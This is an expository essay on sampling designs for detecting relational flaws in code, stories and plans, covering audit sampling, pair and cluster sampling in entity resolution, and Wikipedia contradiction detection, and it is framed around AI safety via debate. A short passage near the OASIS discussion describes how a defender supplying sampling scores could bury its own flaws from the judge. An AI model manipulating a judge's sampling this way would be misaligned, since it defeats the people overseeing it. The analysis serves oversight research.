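# Choosing a sampling unit when flaws in code, stories or plans are relational

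## What a sampling unit is, and when defects can be added up

Sampling means examining some members of a large collection to judge the whole. Auditors sample invoices, factories sample goods, and medical researchers treat the patients in a trial as a sample of everyone who might take the drug. The method suits collections whose quality depends on how many bad members they hold. A crate with forty rotten apples is worse than a crate with four, and a few apples picked at random give some idea of which crate they came from.

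Some flaws in programs, novels and plans lie in how the parts fit together, not in any single part. Two chapters of a novel can contradict each other even if every chapter is fine on its own, and the sixth step of a plan can undo the second even if every step is sensible on its own. Anyone who wants to judge such a work from a sample therefore has to decide whether to draw single parts, pairs, whole chains or something else. The choice matters in particular for AI debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems in which two systems argue in front of a judge. If they argue about whether a large codebase is sound, the judge can read only a little of the code, and how useful that reading is depends on which parts the judge reads together.

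### Units and frames

Auditors already have usable terms for sampling. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), issued by the Irish audit regulator, IAASA, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in a population, in such a way that every sampling unit has a chance of selection. The sampling units are the individual items that make up the population. They can be physical things, such as sales invoices or the balances that customers owe, or units of money. An auditor who samples euros might draw the 48,213th euro of the total that customers owe and then examine the whole customer balance that contains it. With this method, a €10,000 balance is a hundred times as likely to be selected as a €100 balance. The auditor can sample the same accounts by balance or by euro, and the choice determines which balances are most likely to be examined.

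The sampling frame is the list of all units that can be drawn, so a unit missing from the list can't be sampled. *AS 2315*, a standard from the US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, states that an auditor who samples recorded items will not discover that the company left some items out. To look for unrecorded sales, the auditor has to sample from another source, such as shipping documents, and check whether each shipment led to a recorded sale.

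A list of every file in a codebase has no entry for the combination of the login module and the module that deletes accounts. If the fault lies in that combination, it is missing from the sampling frame, just as an unrecorded sale is missing from the sales ledger.

### The additive model

Suppose a population has N items and item i contains an error of size eᵢ. The total error is the sum

T = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N.

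To estimate T, the auditor draws n items at random, adds up their errors and multiplies the sum by N/n. Each item has an n/N chance of entering the sample, so it contributes (n/N)·eᵢ to the sum on average, and multiplying the sum by N/n gives T on average. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor takes every twentieth item from a population of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000 in those 50 items, and projects an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole population.

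The estimate is right on average however the errors are spread, but a single estimate can be badly off. If one of the 1,000 items contained the entire $60,000 error, a sample of 50 would miss it 95% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. The other 5% of the time, the estimate would be $1.2 million. This is one reason to examine very large items individually and sample only the rest, as the PCAOB directs auditors to do when the error in a single item could exceed the amount they are prepared to tolerate.

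A total can also be right while the records behind it are wrong, so adding up errors can miss problems that don't affect the total. IAASA mentions a clerk who posts one customer's payment to another customer's account. One balance is now too high and the other is too low by the same amount, so the total that customers owe stays the same. An auditor checking that total may not count this as a misstatement, even though it may matter a good deal for the risk of fraud.

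### What a clean sample supports

Bugs and typos seldom have a dollar value, so the simplest version of the model counts defective units. Let eᵢ be 1 if a unit is defective and 0 otherwise. Then T/N is the defect rate, p. The interesting case for a judge is a sample with no defective units.

If a fraction p of the units is defective, one random draw is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a defect rate of p or more at 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that a clean sample would be a fluke, with a probability of at most 0.05:

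(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For a rate of 1% in a codebase, the exact formula gives 298.07, so 299 functions, drawn at random and all clean, support the claim that fewer than 1% of the functions are defective.

*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) applies the rule to proofreading. If 20 pages contain no typos, the rule suggests that fewer than 15% of pages have one, and with 200 clean pages the figure falls to 1.5%. In auditing, the PCAOB gives the example of a sample of 60 items with no deviations, which it regards as adequate support for a rate below 5%. This is consistent with the formula, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046. If the sample contains two deviations, the PCAOB considers that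 the auditor may no longer rely on it. This is reasonable, since a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer deviations about 42% of the time even if the true rate were 5%.

The formula does not include N, the population size. Both regulators tell auditors that the size of a large population has practically no effect on the sample size needed, which is much of why sampling appeals to anyone checking a very long artifact. The same 299 functions are enough for a codebase of ten thousand functions or ten million. But the result is a rate, and a 1% defect rate in the larger codebase means 100,000 defective functions.

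A low defect rate is also not very reassuring if one defect is enough to make the whole work fail. The useful quantity is then detection power, the probability that the sample contains everything needed to show at least one flaw. If one function among 10,000 has a fatal defect, a sample of 299 functions has a detection power of about 3%. The judge would have to read 9,500 functions to reach 95%.

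"95% confidence" means that a codebase with a defect rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%, because that probability also depends on what one knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a medical example. An old contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. By the rule of three, the upper bound for the new agent is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. But an analyst who had expected the two agents to be about equally risky, and had been 95% sure that the new one's risk was below 0.75%, would now be 95% sure that it was below 0.11%.

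Winkler and colleagues prefer an analysis of that kind, which uses all the available information, but it needs some information to start from. When they tried various standard ways of expressing ignorance instead, the upper limit ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. For code of unknown origin, there may be little information to use, and then the plain bound is arguably more defensible.

### Flaws that no single unit contains

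The calculation so far assumes that a reader who opens a defective unit will see the defect. If the reader notices it only with probability d, each draw exposes a defect with probability p·d, and the sample must be about 3/(p·d). A reader who misses half the defects needs 598 functions instead of 299. As d approaches zero, the required sample grows without limit.

For some flaws d is exactly zero, because nothing in the unit is wrong. Suppose one function returns a temperature in Celsius, and another function that uses the result expects Fahrenheit. Each matches its own description. Someone could read every function separately, with perfect attention, and never find the fault.

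Auditors distinguish this kind of failure from sampling risk, which is the risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion than the whole population would. Sampling risk shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can go wrong, including choosing a procedure that cannot find the error in question. The PCAOB warns that an auditor may apply a procedure to all transactions and still fail to detect a material misstatement, so a bigger sample would not help.

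A *separable defect* is a flaw that a reviewer can see by inspecting one unit alone, while a *relational flaw* appears only when a reviewer considers two or more units together. The *witness* of a flaw is the smallest set of units that, read together, shows it. The witness determines which sampling units can catch the flaw.

The witness is often a *flawed pair*, two units that are acceptable separately but wrong together. Examples are the Celsius and Fahrenheit functions, and two encyclopedia articles that give different birth years for the same person.

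Some defects don't show up in any pair of sentences. A story might say, in three scattered sentences, that Ana left before Ben, Ben left before Cleo, and Cleo left before Ana. Any two of these sentences are consistent. The first two, for example, give the order Ana, Ben, Cleo. All three together are impossible, because Ana would have had to leave before herself. A reader who checked every pair of sentences in the story would miss this. The witness is a cycle, and cycles can be longer than three. With ten such sentences in a ring, any nine are consistent.

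Sometimes the witness is the whole artifact. For example, if a conference plan has no step for booking a venue, a reader must read every step to prove the omission, because any unread step might contain the booking.

Sampling can still work when the witness is large. Suppose a plan has twelve steps that cost $10,000 each and a budget of $115,000. Any eleven steps fit the budget, so proving the overrun requires all twelve. But because the total cost is a sum, we can estimate it at about $120,000 by multiplying the average cost of a few randomly chosen steps by twelve. Sampling single units fails when the flaw, such as a contradiction, a cycle or a missing step, is not a sum of values that each unit has on its own.

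### Units that auditors build from several records

Accounting has many relational flaws, and auditors often deal with them by using a larger sampling unit. Before a company pays a supplier, its staff will often compare three documents: the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's invoice. An order for 100 chairs, a delivery record for 80 and an invoice for 100 each look fine alone, but together they show that the company is about to pay for 20 chairs that never came.

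An auditor testing this check can sample purchases instead of documents and read each purchase's three documents as one item. A mismatch is a relational flaw among documents but a separable defect of the purchase, so the earlier arithmetic applies. If all 299 sampled purchases match, that supports the claim that fewer than 1% of purchases have a mismatch. The PCAOB takes a similar approach to internal controls, the checks by which a company prevents or catches errors in its books. When only a combination of two or more controls affects the risk of a misstatement, the auditor is to treat the combination as a single procedure and evaluate deviations on that basis.

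A walkthrough uses an even larger unit. In PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin through the company's processes and information systems until it appears in the financial records, using the same documents and technology as the company's staff. At each important point, the auditor asks the staff what the procedures require of them, inspects documents, watches the work and may repeat the controls. The aim is to understand where misstatements could arise that would be material "individually or in combination with other misstatements". Following one transaction is of little use for estimating how often things go wrong, but it can show that a necessary control is missing or badly designed, which is likely to affect every transaction that takes the same route.

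These larger units take little work to sample because someone has already linked their parts. A company with 10,000 purchases has 10,000 bundles of documents to sample from, each linked by a shared order number. Code, stories and plans seldom have an identifier that links everything that has to agree. Without one, the sampling frame has to list all the possible combinations of units, and the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of units.

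Checking one bundle at a time also misses some flaws. If the company pays the same invoice twice, each payment matches an order, a receipt and an invoice, so only someone who looks at both payments will notice the duplicate. Other relational flaws are poorly suited to sampling. For example, companies have different employees approve a payment and record it. Either permission is harmless alone, but an employee who holds both is a risk. The PCAOB says sampling generally does not apply to tests of controls that depend mainly on this separation of duties or that otherwise leave no documentary evidence.

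### Debate about something too long to read

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. Two systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this zero-sum game. Irving and colleagues stress that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. When the debate is about whether an artifact is sound, the *defender* claims that it is, the *challenger* contests the claim, and the *judge* decides.

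The judge does not have to read the whole artifact, even if it runs to a hundred pages, because the two sides reveal small parts of it as they argue. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the proposal, describes a dispute that moves to simpler and simpler factual disagreements until it reaches one the judge can settle.

An early experiment suggests how much a judge's accuracy can depend on who picks the parts it sees. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one each declared a digit in advance and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. Without the advance declarations, it won on 74.4%. Digits are very different from codebases, and the judge was not a person, but it saw no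 more of the image in the debates than it did with random pixels.

Claims about overall quality fit less easily into this format. Suppose the defender says that fewer than 1% of the functions in a codebase have a serious bug. If the challenger shows the judge a bad function, the defender can call it a rare exception, and if the defender shows ten good ones, the challenger can say they were hand-picked. Neither selection reveals the rate, but a random sample can, because neither side controls it. A sample of 299 functions is small enough to argue over, however large the codebase is.

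Irving and colleagues describe another way to settle a dispute over a total, without random sampling. Suppose the defender states how many prime numbers there are below a million and how many lie in each half of that range. If the total is wrong but the counts for the two halves add up to it, at least one of those counts must also be wrong, and the challenger points to it. The defender then splits that half and states a count for each part. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The same method would work for the count of defective functions in a codebase. Larger collections take more rounds, and both sides must be able to compute the count for every subset that comes up.

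Irving and colleagues say the procedure "works perfectly" when the considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but they are not sure that it gives the right outcome in general. It does not in the case of the three sentences about Ana, Ben and Cleo. The claim that the sentences are consistent is false, but if we split them into a pair and a single sentence, each part is consistent. The challenger therefore has no false part to point to and can win only by showing the judge all three sentences at once.

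## Duplicate records: what a random sample of pairs can detect

The simplest way to look for flawed pairs is to sample pairs. Each sampling unit is then two functions, chapters or steps that a reviewer compares, and the sampling frame lists every possible pair. This frame is very large because N items form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 functions form 499,500 pairs and 10,000 functions form almost 50 million.

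### How many pairs a reviewer needs

Suppose the number of flaws of each kind grows in proportion to length, so that a work of N units has cN separable defects and cN flawed pairs. With c = 0.01, a codebase of 1,000 functions has ten defective functions and ten flawed pairs. By the rule of three, sampling about 3/c = 300 functions at random gives a 95% chance of catching a defective one, regardless of the codebase's length.

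Flawed pairs get rarer as the work grows, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of flaws. The share of pairs that are flawed is

cN ÷ [N(N − 1)/2] ≈ 2c/N.

Dividing 3 by this share gives 3N/(2c), the number of random pairs needed for a 95% chance of catching a flawed one.

A reviewer can get more pairs from each unit by joint reading, which means drawing a set of units and comparing every unit with every other. A set of m units contains about m²/2 pairs, so covering 3N/(2c) pairs takes about √(3N/c) units. For c = 0.01, that is about 17√N units.

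| | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Single units to find a separable defect | 300 | 300 |
| Random pairs to find a flawed pair | 150,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Units to read jointly to find a flawed pair | 548 | 1,732 |
| Comparisons among those units | about 150,000 | about 1,500,000 |

These figures are approximate because they round ln(0.05) to −3 and treat the draws as independent. Assuming independence slightly understates the chance of finding a flaw in the shorter codebase, where 150,000 pairs are 30% of all pairs. A reviewer who drew that many pairs without repeating any would have a 97% chance of finding a flaw, and would need about 129,000 pairs for a 95% chance.

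The assumption about growth matters more than the rounding. If every pair of units had the same chance of conflicting, regardless of the work's length, the number of flawed pairs would grow with the square of N. Their share of all pairs would then stay constant, and a fixed number of random pairs would be enough at any length. Whether contradictions in a story, for example, grow this way is an empirical question.

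### Reading and comparing

Joint reading reduces the number of functions a reviewer has to read, but not the number of comparisons. If a reviewer draws 150,000 random pairs from 1,000 functions, each function appears in about 300 pairs, so the reviewer has to read the entire codebase. Joint reading covers about as many pairs by comparing every pair among 548 functions. But if each comparison takes a minute, both methods take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. For the longer codebase, both take 25,000 hours.

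Whether reading or comparing takes more work depends on the flaw. Once someone has read each function and noted its units of measurement, a program can compare the units in 1.5 million pairs with very little effort. Reading is then most of the work, so the square-root reduction in reading is useful. If an expert has to think about every pair, that reduction helps very little.

People reading a novel remember earlier chapters and notice when something conflicts with them. This is much faster than comparing the chapters pair by pair, but they will miss some conflicts. If a reader notices a conflict between two units with probability d, the number of units to read jointly rises to √(3N/(cd)). A reader who notices half the conflicts needs to read 775 functions instead of 548.

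### The chance of catching a given pair

The square root arises because both members of a pair have to be in the sample. If a reviewer reads a fraction f of the units, the sample contains any given unit with probability f and any given pair with probability about f². Reading half of a work covers a quarter of its pairs, and reading a tenth covers one in a hundred.

A sample of 1,732 functions out of 10,000 is 17.3% of the codebase, so it contains about 3% of the pairs. If 100 pairs are flawed, the sample contains three of them on average, which gives a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one pair were flawed, the reviewer would have to read 97.5% of the functions to have the same chance, since 0.975² is about 0.95.

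For a flaw with three members, such as the sentences about Ana, Ben and Cleo, the probability that a random sample contains all three is about f³, where f is the fraction of sentences sampled. With 100 such triples among 10,000 sentences, a reader would need to sample about 3,100 sentences for a 95% chance of catching at least one, and those sentences form about five billion triples.

All this assumes that the flawed pairs have no units in common. Suppose one chapter of a novel gives the wrong birth year for the heroine, and 100 other chapters rely on the right one. All 100 flawed pairs contain that one chapter, so a reader whose sample lacks it will find none. Reading a random 17.3% of the chapters then gives a 17.3% chance of finding the mistake instead of 95%. If the 100 flawed pairs were spread over ten such chapters, with ten pairs each, the chance of finding at least one would be about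 80%.

The chance of detecting a flaw with randomly drawn pairs depends on how many pairs are flawed, not on how the flaws are arranged. A sample of 1.5 million independent draws would still have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100 flawed pairs, because the draws cover nearly every chapter.

Klusowski and Wu (2018), in *Counting Motifs with Graph Sampling*, worked out how much less accurate an estimate of the number of pairs becomes when pairs share a unit. They treat units as points and the pairs of interest as lines between them. Each point enters the sample with probability p, and the observer sees a line only if both of its ends are in the sample. To estimate the total number of lines, the observer divides the number of visible lines by p². For example, three visible lines at p = 0.173 give an estimate of about 3/0.03 = 100.

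If there are M lines and no point touches more than D of them, an estimate with a relative error of ε requires a p of the order of

max{ 1/(√M · ε), D/(M · ε²) }.

The first term is the square-root effect. With M = cN lines, it requires a number of points proportional to √(N/c), as in the calculation above. The second term accounts for lines that share points. When all M lines meet in one point, D equals M, the term becomes 1/ε², and a small sample is not enough. Klusowski and Wu prove that no estimator can do better in the worst case, apart from constant factors.

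### Deciding which records belong to the same person

Databases often hold several records of the same person, with different spellings or addresses and no common identifier. Entity resolution is the task of finding the records that belong together. Duplication is a relational flaw, so people who evaluate entity resolution software have had to work out how to sample pairs.

The number of matching pairs in such databases grows roughly in proportion to the number of records, because most people have only a few records even in a large database. *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results* (Barnes, 2014) starts with five records of two people, which form four matching pairs and six non-matching ones. With ten times as many records and people, there are about 40 matching pairs. The paper gives over 2,000 non-matching pairs, which can't be right, since 50 records form only 1,225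 pairs. The correct figure is about 1,185, so non-matching pairs still grow almost two-hundredfold while matching pairs grow tenfold.

Non-matching pairs far outnumber matching ones even in the most favourable case that *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) considers. In that case, two databases have n records each, without duplicates, and every record in one has a counterpart in the other. Of the n² pairs across the databases, n match, which leaves n − 1 non-matches for every match. One of the paper's test sets combines product listings from Amazon and Google and has 1,300 matches among 4.4 million pairs. A reviewer would need to draw about 10,000 of those pairs at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one match.

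An evaluator usually wants more than one match. Two common measures of the software's quality are pairwise precision, the share of its predicted matches that are true, and pairwise recall, the share of true matches that it finds. The share of all pairs that it classifies correctly is useless here, because software that never predicted a match would be right 99.97% of the time on the Amazon and Google data. Precision is easier to estimate than recall, because the evaluator can sample from the software's list of predicted matches. Recall also depends on the matches that the software missed, which are scattered among millions of non-matches.

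*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that if a fraction r of the pairs are matches and the true recall is R, the estimate of recall from n random pairs has a variance of about R(1 − R)/(n·r). The number of pairs people must label for a given standard error therefore grows in proportion to 1/r. For a recall of 80% and a standard error of five percentage points, the sample must contain about 64 matches, which means labelling about 216,000 random pairs from the Amazon and Google data.

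### Drawing likely matches more often

Entity resolution software normally gives each pair of records a similarity score, based on how close the names, addresses and other fields are. Checking only high-scoring pairs leaves any low-scoring match out of the sampling frame, and Marchant and Rubinstein warn that such filtering introduces a hidden bias. Importance sampling keeps every pair in the frame, draws likely matches more often, and then corrects for the unequal chances of selection.

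Suppose a million pairs contain 1,000 matches, and 900 of these are among the 10,000 pairs with the highest scores. A uniform sample of 2,000 pairs would contain two matches on average. A sample of 1,000 high-scoring pairs and 1,000 of the rest would contain about 90. To correct for the uneven sampling, the evaluator multiplies each result by p/q, where p is the probability of drawing that pair in a uniform sample and q is its probability under the scheme used. High-scoring pairs get a weight of 0.02 and all others 1.98. On average, the weighted matches add up to 2.0 in 2,000 draws, which gives the correct rate of one in a thousand.

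The estimate is right on average, but low-scoring matches still make individual estimates inaccurate. About 90% of the time, the sample contains none of the 100 matches in the low-scoring group, and the evaluator concludes that there are around 900 matches. Most of the remaining time, it contains one, whose large weight raises the estimate to about 1,900. Even so, the scheme is about as precise as a uniform sample of 9,000 pairs.

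Oversampling high-scoring pairs can also make the labels less informative. If the scores were worthless and the high-scoring group held no more than its proportional share of matches, the 2,000 labels would be only as informative as about 1,000 from a uniform random sample. If the evaluator had taken 99% of the sample from the high-scoring group, the labels would be only as informative as about 20.

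OASIS, the method in Marchant and Rubinstein's 2017 paper, reduces this risk by using the labels collected so far to choose which pairs to sample next. It first sorts the pairs into groups with similar scores, typically 30 to 60 groups, and takes each group's average score as the initial estimate of its match rate. It then picks a group and draws a random pair from it. A person labels the pair as a match or a non-match, and OASIS updates the group's estimated match rate before drawing again. Among the pairs that the software rejected, it is designed to draw in proportion to the square root of the estimated chance of a match, so a pair with a 1% chance should come up ten times as often as a pair with a 0.01% chance.

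The estimator for the quality of the software is

F = Σ wₜ yₜ ŷₜ ÷ [ α Σ wₜ ŷₜ + (1 − α) Σ wₜ yₜ ],  with wₜ = p(zₜ)/qₜ(zₜ).

Here zₜ is the t-th pair drawn, yₜ is 1 if the person finds that it matches and 0 otherwise, and ŷₜ is 1 if the software predicted a match and 0 otherwise. F is precision when α is 1, recall when α is 0, and their harmonic mean, the usual compromise, when α is ½. The weight wₜ is p/q as before, except that q changes from draw to draw.

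OASIS also draws a small share of its samples uniformly, 0.1% in the experiments. This gives every pair some chance of selection, including pairs in groups that OASIS could otherwise stop sampling because early labels suggested they contained no matches. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that, with these draws, the estimate converges to the true value as the number of labels grows.

In tests on five entity resolution datasets and one set of tweets, with 1,000 runs per method, OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods for the same accuracy. The savings were largest where non-matches outnumbered matches by about 3,000 to 1. Uniform sampling often took a long time to produce any estimate, because F is undefined until the sample contains a true or predicted match. Grouping pairs by score and sampling each group in proportion to its size was hardly better, because it draws likely matches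 no more often than uniform sampling does. OASIS was only competitive with the other methods on a dataset with 48 non-matches per match, and all methods did about equally well on the tweets, where the two classes were equally common.

Marchant and Rubinstein compared calibrated scores, which approximate the real chance of a match, with raw scores, which do not. Importance sampling with probabilities fixed at the start did considerably worse with raw scores. OASIS lost less because it used the labels to correct its initial guesses gradually. Even with calibrated scores, an OASIS run on a pool of about 54,000 pairs needed about 8,500 labels before its sampling probabilities were close to ideal. Adapting brings little benefit when the initial scores are accurate, as Marchant and Rubinstein found in 2020 when they compared OASIS and a more general successor with the fixed version.

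Importance sampling could help a judge find flawed pairs in a codebase or a story, given a score for how likely two units are to conflict. In a debate, it would matter who supplies the score. If a defender could give its own flawed pairs the lowest scores, and only 0.1% of the draws were uniform, the judge would need about a thousand times as many draws to find one of those pairs as with uniform sampling. The estimate would still provably converge, but a judge with a few hundred draws could not rely on that.

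### Sampling people instead of pairs

PatentsView, a public database of US patents maintained by the American Institutes for Research, has the same problem with inventors. Patents name inventors but give them no standard identifier, so software has to decide which of the millions of mentions refer to the same person. Researchers use the results to study questions such as how immigration affects innovation. The software had almost perfect precision and recall on existing test sets, but staff who worked with the data saw more errors than those scores implied.

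Binette, York and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, evaluated the software by sampling inventors. They drew a mention at random and had someone find every other mention of the same inventor, which produced a cluster, the complete set of records for one person. An inventor with 50 mentions is 50 times as likely to enter the sample as an inventor with one.

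Finding every record in one cluster labels many pairs at once. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (Binette, Baek and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an inventor with 10 records in a database of 1,000,010. Once a reviewer has found all ten, the 45 pairs among them are known matches, and the 10 million pairs that combine one of them with any other record are known non-matches. This works because identity is transitive. If records A and B refer to the same person, and so do B and C, then A and C do too. The labels are also reusable. A complete list of an inventor's patents is useful for evaluating any program, whereas a sample of pairs chosen using one program's scores may be poorly suited to evaluating another.

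The reviewers start with the cluster that the software predicted for the sampled mention. They remove the patents that belong to someone else, then use a search tool to look for patents that the software missed. For the 2023 study, two staff members did this independently for 100 sampled inventors, after some training and a trial run on ten.

### Why the obvious estimate was wrong

Checking the software's predicted matches only among the records in such a sample can greatly overstate its precision, the share of predicted matches that are correct. Binette and colleagues tested this on 10,000 artificial records with known identities, of which 1,000 were duplicates. They used a deliberately poor algorithm that linked two records if, for example, they had the same first name, last name and birth year. Its true precision was 52% and its recall was 83%. They then drew 200 records, added all other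 records of the same people, and calculated precision within this set. Over 5,000 repetitions, the result was usually close to 100% and never below 80%.

The reason is the f² effect. False links are relational flaws between people, and a small sample of people rarely includes both people in a false link. With the stated precision and recall, the algorithm must have made about 1,600 links, of which about 770 were false. A true link joins two records of one person, and the sample includes both if it includes either, which happens about 4% of the time. A false link joins two different people, and if each has one record, the chance that the sample includes both is about 0.04%. On average, the sample therefore contains about 33 true links and less than one false link.

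A somewhat larger sample does not fix the bias. In a second simulation, the researchers treated PatentsView's clusters as the truth and moved 10% of the records to wrong clusters. The naive estimate of precision was 19.5 percentage points too high with both 100 and 400 sampled clusters. Binette and colleagues warn that the bias can also make one program look better than another on a test set when it is worse on the full data.

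The remedy is to count the links that leave the sample. The software's links are all on file, so if it has joined a sampled inventor's patent to a stranger's, the evaluator can see the error without having sampled the stranger. For each sampled cluster i, let aᵢ be the number of predicted links inside it, oᵢ the number of predicted links from its records to records outside it, and sᵢ its size. Apart from a small correction for the bias of ratios, the estimator is

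precision ≈ Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ) ÷ Σ ((aᵢ + oᵢ/2)/sᵢ).

Links inside a true cluster are correct, and links that leave it are false. Each false link counts half because it touches two clusters and the evaluator could find it from either one. Large clusters enter the sample more often, so dividing by sᵢ corrects for the sampling probability, as dividing by p² does in joint reading and multiplying by p/q does in OASIS. For recall, the numerator stays the same and the denominator becomes Σ (tᵢ/sᵢ), where tᵢ is the number of pairs in the true cluster.

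Suppose the sample consists of two inventors. The first has four patents. The software has put three of them in a cluster with two patents of a namesake and left the fourth on its own. This creates three correct links among the inventor's own patents and six false links to the namesake's, so a = 3, o = 6 and s = 4. The second inventor has two patents, correctly linked, so a = 1, o = 0 and s = 2. The estimated precision is (3/4 + 1/2) ÷ (6/4 + 1/2) = 62.5%. The naive estimate would be 100%, because it would include only the four correct links.

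In the simulation with a true precision of 52%, the corrected estimates centred on that value. They used the same samples as the naive estimates. In the simulation based on PatentsView, with 10% of records in the wrong place, the average error was at most 0.2 percentage points. A single estimate was typically off by about 4 points with 100 clusters and 2.6 points with 400.

On the real data, the two staff members' labels gave precision estimates of 88% and 87% and recall estimates of 95% and 96%. The standard errors for precision were about 3.5 points, so 100 inventors were enough to show that precision was well below 100%. Binette and colleagues note that these estimates may be slightly too high. The reviewers started from the software's answer, kept it when they found nothing wrong, and probably missed some mistakes.

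### What cluster sampling needs

A small sample of clusters can still mislead if it happens to contain no errors. In further simulations with artificial records, Binette and colleagues found that samples of 200 clusters sometimes included no missed matches. The formula then gave a recall of 100% with a standard error of zero, although the true recall was 97%. With 200 clusters, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so considerably less often. With 400 clusters, drawn in proportion to size, they contained it at least 90% of the time, and with 800, about 95% of the time.

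If every inventor has the same chance of selection, the sample will seldom include the few prolific inventors whose large clusters contain many of the errors. In a simulation with PatentsView data, this made estimates of pairwise precision unreliable. Sampling clusters in proportion to their size solves that problem but yields few small clusters, so estimates are noisy for measures that count every inventor equally, such as the share of inventors whose records are all correctly grouped.

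Most flawed pairs in code, stories and plans don't form clusters that a reviewer could sample in this way, because conflict is not transitive. If chapter 2 contradicts chapter 9 and chapter 9 contradicts chapter 14, chapters 2 and 14 may still agree. But the first part of the PatentsView procedure doesn't require transitivity. A reviewer can draw one unit at random and search the rest for units that conflict with it, provided the search is good enough to find them.

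## Contradictions in Wikipedia: drawing one fact and searching for its opposite

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of English Wikipedia contradicts itself. It uses *anchored search*, which means drawing one unit at random and searching the rest for conflicts. The paper's system, CLAIRE, uses a language model to look for conflicting passages, and people check what it finds.

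### What counts as an inconsistent fact

The sampling unit is an atomic fact, a short statement that carries one piece of information and makes sense on its own. For example, according to the article on Oscar Niemeyer, a Brazilian minister chose the 29-year-old Lúcio Costa in 1936 to design a new ministry building. One atomic fact in that sentence is that Costa was 29 in 1936. Costa's article gives his birth date as 27 February 1902, so he was 33 or 34.

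A fact f from a collection of documents C is inconsistent if some set of documents E in the collection refutes it:

f is inconsistent if there is an E ⊆ C such that E refutes f.

E can contain several documents, so the witness can be larger than a pair. The article on Egyptian hieroglyphs dates the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. According to a second article, that sentence is on a seal impression from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen and dates from the 28th or 27th century, which is compatible with the first date. A third article dates the seal impression to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century. Semnani and colleagues count this as a contradiction that appears only when a reader combines the passages.

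Ordinary fact-checking against Wikipedia assumes that Wikipedia agrees with itself, so a checker can stop at the first passage that supports a claim. FEVEROUS, a dataset for testing fact-checking software, labels claims "supported" on that basis, but Semnani and colleagues estimate that other Wikipedia passages contradict 7.3% of those claims. Anyone looking for contradictions therefore has to keep searching after finding support. One conflicting passage is enough to prove an inconsistency, but proving that a fact is consistent would require reading the rest of Wikipedia.

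### How CLAIRE searches

CLAIRE searches an index of all Wikipedia passages, tables and infoboxes. The index stores each one as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A query returns 15 passages with similar meanings, and a language model puts the most relevant ones first.

The system receives a fact and the paragraph it came from, and has ten steps to investigate. At each step, the language model chooses an action based on what it has found so far. It can search again with a new question, request an explanation of an unfamiliar term, such as the tie-break rules in tennis, or request clarification of who or what a name refers to.

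Clarifying who or what a fact refers to prevents many false alarms. The article on the gunmaker John Browning gives 1859 as the birth year of a Jonathan Browning, and another article describes a gunsmith of the same name born in 1805. The dates don't conflict, because the younger man was the older one's son.

CLAIRE then scores the fact from 0 (no contradiction) to 1 (definite contradiction). A person reads the evidence and decides whether the fact is contradicted.

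### The estimate from 700 facts

Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts uniformly at random from a copy of Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 as potentially inconsistent, and people confirmed 23 of these. The estimated rate is 23/700, or 3.3%, with a margin at 99% confidence of

2.576 × √(0.033 × 0.967 / 700) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 664 facts for a margin of five points in the worst case, a rate of 50%. Because the actual rate was much lower, the margin was narrower. As with the auditors' samples, Wikipedia's size doesn't enter the formula.

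Without the human check, the estimate would have been 6.3%. The software's common mistakes included treating rounded numbers as conflicts and comparing facts about different periods. Some human decisions are also debatable, such as whether a population of 4.8 million contradicts one of 5 million.

In *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, Bayer (2025) gives the headline result as 80 million inconsistent facts, which implies about 2.4 billion facts in total.

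The paper also gives much higher rates for individual subjects, from 5.6% for mathematics to 17.7% for history. An appendix describes these as rates of "potentially inconsistent claims", which suggests that they include facts that CLAIRE flagged and people rejected. They cannot be rates of confirmed inconsistencies, because all of them exceed the overall rate of 3.3%. But CLAIRE flagged only 6.3% of the sample, and every subject except mathematics has a rate of at least 9.4%. Both figures could be right only if over 80% of the facts were about mathematics, or if many facts belonged to none of the subjects. There were also only 23 confirmed cases in total, so the subject rates are weak evidence that history articles are less consistent than mathematics articles.

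### What anchored search changes

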